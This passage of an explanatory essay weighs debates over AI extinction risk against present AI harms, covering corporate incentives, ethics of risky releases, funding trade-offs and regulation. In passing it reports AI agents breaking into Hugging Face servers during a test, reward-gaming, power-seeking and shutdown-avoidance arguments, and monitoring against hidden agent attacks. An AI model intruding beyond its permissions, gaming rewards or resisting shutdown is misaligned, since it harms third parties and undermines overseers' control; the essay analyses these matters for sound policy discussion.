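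These shares are approximate. A language model sorted the articles, and Allaham and colleagues found that it put about 15% of a test sample into a clearly wrong category. They also could not collect most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls. The shares don't measure prominence, since a front-page story and a short item on page 20 each count as one article. The data also end almost two years before Coxon resigned.

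In a more detailed comparison of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same team (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that only 9.3% of the articles mentioned over-reliance on AI or loss of human agency, fewer than mentioned any other category. That would worry anyone concerned about gradual disempowerment, but talk of extinction may not be the cause. Reporters have no event to write about when people lose their judgment slowly, so editors might neglect the subject even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

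None of these figures shows what legislators, foundations or editors would have done without the warnings. Researchers could test this better by following the same committees or newspapers before and after a sudden wave of extinction news and comparing them with others that gave it less attention. September 2026 brought such a wave, so this test is now possible. Even a good test might not end the dispute, because people would still disagree about how likely extinction is and how to divide limited resources.

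### Do companies gain from talk of extinction?

Many critics add that the distraction benefits AI companies. In Fast Company Middle East, Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, noted that the signatories of the 2023 statement included some of the few people with the power to stop or redirect the development they warned about. She compared them to an American president asking somebody to issue an executive order. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if company leaders thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres.

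Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects as clearly false three accounts of how AI companies might benefit from talk of extinction. The first is that a product capable of killing everyone sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. The second is that a newspaper that writes about extinction has less space for plagiarism and water use. The third is that if the public thinks AI is too dangerous for most companies, governments may reserve it for a few large ones.

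His best evidence is that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Worried researchers may have been more likely to take part, but commercial interest can't explain all of their answers. Geoffrey Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak freely about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million. Yann LeCun, on the other hand, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried.

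Company leaders also held these views before they could profit from them. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he wasn't working in technology. This makes it very unlikely that he invented the fear to sell Claude.

But a sincere belief can still be profitable, and not all the critics accuse the companies of lying. Ball reports that Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, thinks claims about existential threats may create a smokescreen "whether intentionally or not". Alexander's evidence is strong against the claim that the companies invented the fear, but weaker against the claim that a real fear happens to help their business. The comparison with tobacco has a similar weakness. Cigarette makers had no reason to advertise that smoking kills, but a dangerous AI model may also be a very capable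 one, so warning about its dangers could help sell it.

The three benefits are not equally plausible. Fear doesn't reliably attract investors. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell during the September warnings, though share prices have many causes. Fear may also bring stricter rules, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, but these could still favour large companies. If compulsory tests cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, a company with billions in revenue could easily pay, while a start-up might have to close. Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by applying such tests only to the largest models. Critics would have better evidence than share prices if a company opposed rules on fraud, copyright or privacy while warning about extinction.

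Talk of machines out of control can also shift responsibility away from companies. Ball objects that reporters described the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face as having "gone rogue", as if no company had been involved. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames OpenAI's poor security and points out that people could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. Ball is right that OpenAI failed. But someone who fears extinction can accept all of this and be more worried, because OpenAI had an off switch and for days nobody there knew they needed to use it.

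## When is it wrong to release a system its makers may not be able to control?

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in September 2026, left Anthropic and the AI industry altogether. He was 27 and had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious, according to The Straits Times. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that his posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight.

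Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not say it was fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He also objected to private companies deciding alone whether to develop such powerful systems.

Coxon was accusing the companies of betting other people's lives, whereas gamblers usually bet their own money. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that this difference matters morally because people take risks, run them or impose them on others. A good outcome also doesn't prove that a decision was right. Hansson imagines an engineer who lets a very heavy load cross a bridge without first reinforcing it, despite a 50% chance that the bridge will collapse. Even if it holds, most people would say she acted wrongly. Similarly, a company can be wrong to release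 an AI system even if the system never hurts anyone.

Philosophy and law offer three tests for such a release: whether the people at risk have consented, whether they get a fair share of the benefits, and whether those creating the risk take reasonable care.

### Did the people at risk agree?

Many philosophers think people have a right not to be put at risk of harm, as well as a right not to be harmed. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) points out that it is hard to say what this right involves. If imposing a risk required the consent of everyone exposed to it, any resident could forbid everyone else to drive in their town. Hansson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, concludes that the right must sometimes give way. Robert Nozick saw no natural threshold for how large a risk must be to violate someone's rights. If stealing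 a penny violates them, it is unclear why a small chance of serious harm should not.

People who use a chatbot have chosen to use it, but Hugging Face never agreed to take part in the OpenAI test that ended with a break-in to its servers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, notes that before Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, they will have to disclose their risks in a prospectus, perhaps including existential ones. An investor who finds those risks too high can decline to buy, while everyone else faces the same danger without such a choice. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, supports Gary Marcus's call to boycott the two companies' consumer products, but people who stop giving the companies money would still face the risk.

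Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they did not know what position they would have in society. John Rawls thought they would choose to make the worst position as good as possible, while John Harsanyi thought they would choose the best average result. A rule based only on the worst outcome would probably forbid releasing an AI system that had a small chance of causing extinction, while a rule based on the average might allow it if the benefits were large enough. Hansson objects that people with different attitudes to risk would not agree on the same rule.

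In practice, elected governments decide on behalf of their citizens. Leaving this decision to them would partly answer Coxon's complaint that companies are deciding alone. But the American government cannot consent for people in Kenya, who would be just as exposed to a permanent loss of control.

### Who gains and who bears the risk?

Hansson's own solution allows people to expose someone to a risk if doing so is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger each other, but each also gets to drive. The exchange can involve different kinds of risk and benefit, so a town might accept the risk from a chemical plant's lorries because it needs the plant's products.

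A risk can fail this test even when a country as a whole gains more than it loses. Hansson describes a polluting factory in Sweden whose benefits to the population as a whole outweigh its harms. The neighbours bear all the health risks but receive only a small share of the money, so they may lose more than they gain. Tools that make fake sexual images are a clearer case, because the women in the pictures bear the harm and usually get nothing from the tool.

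General-purpose AI does better on this test, since even people who never pay for it could benefit from a new medicine. But the largest gains go to a few people. Nolan reports that Anthropic's planned share sale could value it at close to $2 trillion. Ordinary people also cannot expose AI companies to a similar risk in return, as drivers do with each other. The companies' executives have a strong reason to be careful, because they would die too if AI killed everyone, but that does not mean anyone else has agreed to the risk.

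A fairer arrangement could compensate fraud victims from a levy on AI companies, or provide useful AI systems cheaply in poor countries. These measures would help with recoverable harms but would not make up for extinction, which would also end the benefits.

### How much care is enough?

Negligence law has a simple formula for reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while nobody was aboard to look after it. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). The owner owes the precaution if

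B < P × L

Suppose an AI developer could delay a release by a month, at a cost of $50 million, to repair a flaw that has a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected loss is 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million. This is more than the delay would cost, so the developer should delay. If the repair only reduced the chance of the loss, the calculation would use the size of that reduction instead of 0.1%.

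| Reduction in the chance of a $100 billion loss | Expected loss avoided | Does the formula require a $50 million delay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | $10 million | No |
| 0.05 percentage points | $50 million | Borderline |
| 0.1 percentage points | $100 million | Yes |
| 1 percentage point | $1 billion | Yes, even if it cost almost 20 times as much |

The answer changes if the developer's estimate of the risk is wrong by a factor of ten, and nobody can measure a 1 in 1,000 chance of something that has never happened. Expert surveys do not solve this. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of AI. The second figure should not be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could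 cause such an outcome. Both figures also cover AI as a whole, not the single release a company has to decide about.

Hansson gives an example of how high stakes change what counts as knowledge. Someone who has carefully checked a revolver and said it is empty can still reasonably refuse to let another person point it at their head and pull the trigger. Likewise, a developer whose tests found nothing dangerous may know enough to sell a writing assistant, but not enough to risk everyone's life on the result.

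Where the probability is unknown, international treaties and European law often use the precautionary principle, which allows action against a danger to health or the environment when there are scientific reasons to suspect it but no conclusive proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* says one motive for such principles is that people have often ignored early warnings and suffered avoidable damage. Smith instead suggests separating how probable a harm is from how normal it would be. An agent's escape from a well-guarded test would call for a special explanation, but an escape from a test with its filters off, no live monitoring and a route to the internet would hardly need one. A company that runs the second kind of test is careless even if nobody can calculate the chance of an escape.

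Multiplying probability by harm also fails when nobody could compensate the loss. The formula makes most sense when a decision covers many similar cases. If compulsory seat belts reduce a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, they will actually save about 100 people a year, because random variation mostly averages out. Extinction can happen only once, so it has no long-run average. Money is also a poor measure of a loss that would leave nobody alive to compensate.

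Setting L to infinity doesn't help, because the formula would then require any precaution against any chance of extinction, however small. If AI might also prevent a pandemic that would kill everyone, the formula would forbid both releasing it and holding it back.

### An experiment on society

TheWrap quotes a complaint by the technology analyst Dilip Sarangan: "When did society become a testing environment?" The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel had already taken this comparison seriously in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. Some of that experience can come only from use, so van de Poel asks when such an experiment on society is acceptable. He lists 16 conditions, based on principles of medical ethics. Six of them show how much depends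 on the way a developer releases a model:

| Condition | Model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks | Not met if the developer skipped safer trials | Not met if the developer skipped safer trials |
| Somebody monitors the effects | Possible, at some cost to privacy | Possible only in part |
| Somebody can stop the experiment | Yes, if they notice the problem | No |
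| Use grows in stages | Possible, as with Mythos Preview | Hard, because early recipients can pass the model on |
| People can withdraw | Users can, bystanders cannot | Users can, bystanders cannot |
| Harm is reversible, or victims get compensation | Often for fraud, never for extinction | The same, but those responsible are harder to trace |

Van de Poel also asks for approval by democratically legitimate bodies, a form of consent that is more workable than giving everyone a veto. His conditions are useful where the Hand formula fails, because a company can check whether it is able to stop a system even if it doesn't know the probability of a disaster. The conditions have no set weights, but it seems reasonable to demand much stronger evidence of safety before a release that nobody can reverse.

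### When a user does the harm

A fraudster who clones a voice is fully responsible for the fraud, but the company that supplied the software may also be responsible, because one party's full responsibility does not rule out another's. The supplier's responsibility depends mainly on what it could foresee and what it could reasonably have done about it. A shop that sells a kitchen knife to an ordinary customer has done nothing wrong, even if the customer later stabs someone, but the shop would also be to blame if the customer had announced the plan at the counter.

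xAI could soon see that people were using Grok to undress women in photographs, and it had the means to stop them. It was much harder for Anthropic to recognise the hackers who posed as security testers. But once a company knows about a trick like that, it has less excuse the next time. The developer of an open-weight model can't watch its users, but it knows in advance that some of them will remove the safeguards.

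When an agent breaks into a company without being told to, there is no criminal user to blame. The people who built it, ran it and gave it access share the responsibility. If a business connected a model to its payment system against the developer's advice, the business would bear much of the blame. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had all of these roles.

The Hand formula can cover misuse if it counts only the misuse risk that a release adds. The less risk a model adds, the fewer precautions its developer must take. But every developer can then argue that its own model adds little because other developers offer similar ones.

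### The developers' defences

Developers make the same argument about losing control. They say that if they held back, a less careful rival would go ahead. Nolan reports Coxon's view that people at Anthropic understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust nobody else to act responsibly.

This defence depends on the careful company's system replacing the rival's. Suppose the careful company's system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's has a 2% chance. If the careful company's system keeps the rival's from ever being built, the risk falls from 2% to 1%. If both companies release their systems and the two risks are independent, the total risk is about 3%. The careful company may also have made the rival hurry.

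People disagree about whether anyone could stop the race. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that TheWrap quotes, argues that China would continue if the United States stopped. The AI researcher David Krueger thinks that company leaders are frightened and want someone to end the race, but wrongly believe that nobody can. In testimony on openparliament.ca, he points out that the race needs huge numbers of chips and the energy to run data centres, so cutting off access to these would slow it. No company could do this alone. The defence that others would continue anyway therefore has some force today, but a company that relies on it should also work to end the race.

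The companies' record on this is mixed. Fortune reports that both paused some tests after the incidents of summer 2026. Amodei has since called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said he favours voluntary steps and binding rules to slow development. But OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on August 28, according to Nolan.

Another defence is that people will die during a delay who could have been saved. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei thinks AI could bring enormous advances in fields such as biology and neuroscience. If it led to a medicine that saves 100,000 people a year, a six-month delay would result in 50,000 more deaths. If the delay also reduced the chance of a disaster that kills a million people from 2% to 1%, it would save 10,000 lives on average, so the delay would do more harm than good. But if the disaster would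 kill all 8 billion people, the same reduction would save 80 million lives on average. The defence is therefore stronger when the feared disaster is limited than when it is extinction.

Companies can also often provide the benefits without the full risk. A medical researcher may need a powerful model, but not one that anybody can download or that has free access to the internet. Seriously ill patients may be willing to accept more risk for a faster cure, just as some take experimental drugs and risk only their own lives. But an AI system that its makers can't control could endanger other people too.

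Developers can also argue that using a technology teaches them how to make it safe, as happened with car airbags. Before airbags became common around 1990, engineers tested them with dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. The airbags still caused a considerable number of injuries, which engineers reduced by studying real accidents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Chatbots probably improve in the same way, because developers cannot anticipate everything that millions of users will ask. But most of the airbag injuries were minor and people noticed them, whereas engineers could not have learned from an accident that killed everyone.

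Some developers hope that more powerful AI will work out how to make its successors safe. Nolan attributes this view to Pachocki, among others. This may be possible, but people would have to trust the system before they knew how to make such systems trustworthy. Using several AI systems to check each other might help less than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves that each fail once in 1,000 times. If they are in the same building, the chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion, because a single fire could destroy them all. AI systems that learned from similar data may likewise share a weakness.

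### Should companies that believe their own warnings stop?

Joy Buolamwini, who campaigns against biased AI, argues in AIPressRoom's *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* that companies could show they are serious about protecting humanity by not releasing tools they claim could end it. The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* extends the objection from releasing such a product to building it. Both have a point that a company's beliefs matter, because ignoring a known danger is worse than failing to notice it.

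But most people who give these warnings don't think today's products could end humanity. TheWrap reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who publicly agreed with Coxon, considers the risk from present models low. He fears superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves. A company can therefore sell a chatbot without contradicting its warnings, although the income may help it build the system it fears. Holding back a release would not be enough, since a model can do damage before its release, as happened at Hugging Face.

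The critics' argument is much stronger against building superintelligence at all. Hubinger says that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for keeping such a system aligned with human intentions and is not clearly on track to get one. To justify going ahead on the grounds that a rival's system would be worse, a company in that position would have to show that its own system was safer, which it does not yet know how to do.

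## How should limited money and effort be divided between present and future risks?

Evan Hubinger thinks Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence aligned. That could be a reason for governments and foundations to pay more people to look for one, or to spend the money instead on problems that people already know how to reduce, such as fraud.

The choice depends more on what the next dollar would achieve, which economists call its marginal effect, than on which risk is worse overall. Human extinction would be worse than any amount of fraud, but if nobody had a promising idea for preventing it, spending another $1 million on it would achieve nothing, while the same sum might help banks block thousands of false payment requests. The next dollar can also achieve more against extinction than against fraud, because a neglected problem often has cheap first steps that nobody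 has taken.

### The case for present harms first

Women whose photographs Grok altered and people who lost their savings to a chatbot have already suffered, so a funder who helps them doesn't have to rely on a forecast. The funder can also run a trial to find out whether the money helped, which nobody can do for efforts to prevent human extinction. For example, a bank could delay unusual transfers for a random half of its customers and compare the two halves' losses after a year.

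Fairness is another reason to start with present harms, for anyone who thinks help should go first to those least able to protect themselves. A company can hire lawyers and security experts after hackers steal its data, but a pensioner who loses her savings or a schoolgirl shown in a fake sexual image usually can't.

*Red teaming existential risk from AI* repeats the distraction argument and adds that people should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence, since experts have the same mental biases as everyone else. That goes too far, because uncertainty can be a reason to investigate, as when a doctor who can't tell whether a lump is cancer orders a biopsy. And although present harms are certain, it is uncertain how well the remedies work. Researchers could test most measures against fraud or fake images, but have tested few so far.

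### The case for survival first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for putting survival first in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Developers don't design a model's behaviour in detail. They adjust billions of numbers until the outputs look good, without understanding how those numbers produce them.
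2. Training therefore selects for good behaviour during training, not for good aims. Evolution similarly gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar contained energy, and humans then invented sweeteners that contain none.
3. An AI system far more capable than people would probably pursue aims that nobody chose, and use land and energy that people need. Humans destroy orangutans' forests without hating orangutans.
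4. People would lose the conflict, just as they lose to a strong chess program whose moves they can't predict.

If this is right, the work has to be done beforehand, because nobody can do it afterwards. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers must align an AI system before it is powerful enough to kill them, so they can never fully test their methods under the conditions that matter. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments also need to start before AI changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, because building the institutions to govern it will take years.

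Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares the problem to operating space probes, which engineers can't reach after launch. NASA's Viking 1 Mars lander could receive new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. Engineers couldn't fix the mistake because it had cut the radio link they needed to send a correction. A developer who relies on an off switch has the same problem if the AI system can disable it.

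Critics reply that developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems, whose failures people survive. The Hugging Face break-in was one such failure. Yudkowsky responds with the example of the Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993 despite careful preparation and experience with earlier probes. But Viking 1 worked on Mars for six years before it failed, so a project that allows only one try can succeed, though it justifies much more care than engineers would take with a household appliance.

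A review in Lawfare identifies three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. The answers affect what funders should pay for. Yudkowsky and Soares want countries to stop before superintelligence exists, so their plan needs diplomacy more than research grants.

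### Would AI systems want that much power?

Many arguments for existential risk rely on "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will all seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this idea combines three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many agents would therefore pursue power.
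- Many agents would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose its own permanently and catastrophically.

The first claim doesn't establish the third. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument that AI would cause extinction has to show that AI systems would lack any comparable restraint.

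Thorstad accepts that training often produces slightly wrong goals. One simple agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. But he thinks no known example comes close to the third claim. He also asked GPT-4o whether it would do what a superintelligent system does in a well-known scenario, which is to give every human tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

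That test is weak evidence, because Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a model can refuse harmful requests and still behave badly without being asked to.

Thorstad is more convincing on the mathematical arguments. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, most possible sets of goals favour avoiding shutdown, because staying on keeps more options open. Thorstad objects that the number of possible goals is weak evidence of which goals training will produce. For example, a decent person is unlikely to harm an old lady at a crossing, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her across.

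Thorstad has found gaps in important arguments for the risk from AI systems that seek power, but he hasn't shown that the risk is small. His objections also don't apply to the risk of people using AI to make a deadly virus. Still, a funder persuaded by his objections should lower their estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI. Thorstad points out that the money saved needn't go to reducing present AI harms, since work on poverty, global health and climate change also becomes relatively more attractive.

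### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a third position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect people to stay in control of AI, as they have with earlier technologies. They worry most that companies and governments will use AI to increase inequality, weaken the free press or watch citizens. They consider these risks extremely serious but unlikely to end humanity.

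They also object to weighing an AI catastrophe by its probability times its harm, as the Hand formula does. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from records of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the cards in the deck. Neither method works for an AI catastrophe, so experts give personal judgments that often differ by factors of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates.

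They recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Many of the measures are useful however AI develops, such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) adds helping schools, hospitals and power grids find their own security flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They prefer resilience to restricting models because restrictions depend on a single barrier, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They admit that governments have done little to build resilience. It requires money and cooperation from many agencies, while a president can restrict a company with one order.

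Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their other proposals, such as encouraging competition and open-weight models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Resilience also works best against harm that people can recover from. DNA screening could help prevent an engineered pandemic, but measures that only help with recovery, such as a hospital's backup systems, would be useless after human extinction.

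*AI as Normal Technology* argues that companies will give AI systems important tasks only after the systems have behaved well on less important ones. The break-in at Hugging Face challenges this argument because it happened during a test, before anyone had trusted the agents with anything important, though OpenAI did stop them. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, also rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it.

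People on both sides usually want the same outcome. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For instance, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree on how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. One podcast's guests don't represent everyone, but the result suggests that better evidence could narrow the dispute.

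When a government divides money between present and future risks, it is making a judgment about them, even if it refuses to state probabilities because they are unreliable. If it gives all of a $10 billion budget to hospital security, it is acting as though alignment research would do less good. But it doesn't need an exact probability. It can work out how much a measure would have to reduce the risk to be worth the money, then ask whether a reduction that large is plausible.

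### What is a small reduction in risk worth?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies a method that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. These agencies value a "statistical life" at about $10 million. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

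The value of a measure that reduces the risk of extinction is then

population × reduction in risk × value of a life

For a country of 340 million people, about the population of the United States, the result depends heavily on the second number. The table compares the result with a hypothetical programme that prevents a quarter of $20 billion in yearly fraud. The $20 billion is close to the FBI's total for reported losses in 2025, of which $893 million was AI-related.

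| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points | 340,000 expected deaths × $10 million | $3.4 trillion |
| Reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in a million | 340 expected deaths × $10 million | $3.4 billion |
| Prevent a quarter of $20 billion in fraud | 0.25 × $20 billion | $5 billion a year |
| Prevent a quarter of reported AI-related losses | 0.25 × $893 million | $223 million a year |

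If all four cost the same, the first is worth 680 times as much as a year of the large fraud programme, but the second is worth less than a year of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by about 1.5 in a million would be worth the same as one year of the programme. If the programme worked for ten years, the equivalent reduction would be about 15 in a million. Nobody has measured how much any spending lowers the risk of extinction, and no experiment could distinguish a reduction of 1 in a million from one of 3 in a million, or from none.

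The comparison also leaves out the distress of fraud victims and, for extinction, everyone outside one country and all future generations. Someone who values future generations would value preventing extinction much more highly, but the argument doesn't depend on this. Shulman and Thornley also conclude, from a standard cost-benefit analysis based on the interests of people alive today, that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

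Jones calculates the best level of spending. In his main scenario, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within about ten years. Money could prevent at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would prevent half of the preventable part. Under these assumptions, the best level is 15.8% of GDP every year. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, either because the risk was tiny or because spending hardly reduced it.

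These percentages look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and, in the model, lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. The calculation appears to include ten years of spending in the risk reduction but only one year in the cost.

Jones's more modest claim may still hold. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, where Jones teaches, reports that Jones thinks the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion, a year. Over ten years, that is $3.1 trillion, which would be worth spending if it reduced the risk by about 0.09 percentage points. In his main scenario, it would reduce the risk by only about 0.03 points. But that scenario's assumptions are guesses, and the first few billion dollars could do far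 more good than in his model if they paid for cheap, obvious precautions that developers have skipped.

Jones supports his conclusion with the example of Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk, so they might accept a similar sacrifice to reduce a similar danger from AI. However, doctors could count Covid deaths every day, and people could see that staying at home reduced infections. Nobody has comparable evidence that a given AI safety programme works.

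### What 272 experts think

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and the results appeared in June 2026.

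For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy. The experts considered one scenario in which companies and governments carried on as before, and another in which companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions.

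The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if nothing changed.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance of catastrophe, with precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at making weapons | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
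| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order means little because the average severity ratings ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. The list also isn't clearly weighted toward present or future harms. It includes misinformation, which is already common; AI-designed weapons of mass destruction, which are not; and competition between developers, which makes many kinds of harm more likely.

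The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no new precautions are taken. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of calculation because the risks overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, for instance, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

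The definition of catastrophe also makes the figures sound more alarming than they are. At $10 million per life, a million deaths equal a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the $100 billion financial threshold. An expert could reach that threshold by adding up five years of worldwide fraud, without any single disaster. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that in a year. The next level down still ends at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

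The choice of experts probably pushed the estimates up as well. Some volunteered through a public form, and only 20% of the 826 invitees the researchers could track completed the survey. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to spend time on it. Experts also rated only the risks they knew well, which may be the ones that worry them most. As few as 34 people rated some risks. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though mostly for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people instead of a million.

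The study's finding about responsibility depends less on exact probabilities. For nearly every risk, the experts considered AI users and the general public highly or extremely vulnerable, but gave the public little or moderate responsibility for reducing the danger. They assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated developers as less vulnerable than the public, and companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable. Aviation is similar in that passengers die in crashes that manufacturers and regulators have to prevent, but airlines work under compulsory standards and can face large claims for damages. An AI developer bears the whole cost of extra precautions, while other people get most of the benefit.

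Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which precautions would work or what they would cost. The experts thought precautions would cut the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points, but each may have had different precautions in mind. A government can therefore use the study to decide which dangers to examine first, but not where to spend its money.

### Where the next dollar should go

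Suppose a government has $200 million to spend. The first $100 million it spends on monitoring AI agents would reduce the risk of extinction by 10 in a million, and the second by only 1 in a million, because the first pays for the best ideas. If each reduction of 1 in a million is worth $3.4 billion, the first $100 million provides a benefit worth $34 billion and the second provides one worth $3.4 billion. Spending $100 million on a fraud prevention programme would save $5 billion. The government should therefore spend $100 million on each, even if it considers extinction by far the greater risk. These figures are invented, and with some other figures it should spend everything on one of the two.

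Better evidence on what works could therefore be more useful than another survey of how worried experts are. Researchers can't directly measure a reduction in extinction risk, but they can measure steps towards it, such as how many hidden attacks by AI agents a monitoring system catches in a test. A funder could begin with measures that address both present and future risks, run trials where possible, and move money elsewhere when the results are disappointing.

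Money and people also don't move freely between the two kinds of work. A researcher who studies what happens inside a language model may be little help to a fraud helpline, and a police force can't easily spend its budget on alignment research. The total doesn't have to stay the same, either. Jones suggests taxing the chips that run AI and spending the revenue on safety research, which would take the money from the companies that create the risk without cutting the budget for fraud victims.

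## What do governments require of AI developers, and which risks are covered?

A government can also reduce risks at little expense to itself by requiring developers to pay for precautions. When Bengio and colleagues published their report in February 2026, only a few jurisdictions had begun to require this by law, and most risk management was voluntary. Since then, the European Union has gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Illinois has become the first American state to require outside audits, while the US federal government still relies mainly on developers' promises.

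Laws for frontier developers mostly concern weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. Separate laws cover sexual deepfakes and the labeling of AI-made content. Very few laws deal with disempowerment.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act covers companies that offer AI in the EU, wherever they are based. Since August 2, 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models, normally those whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations, must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

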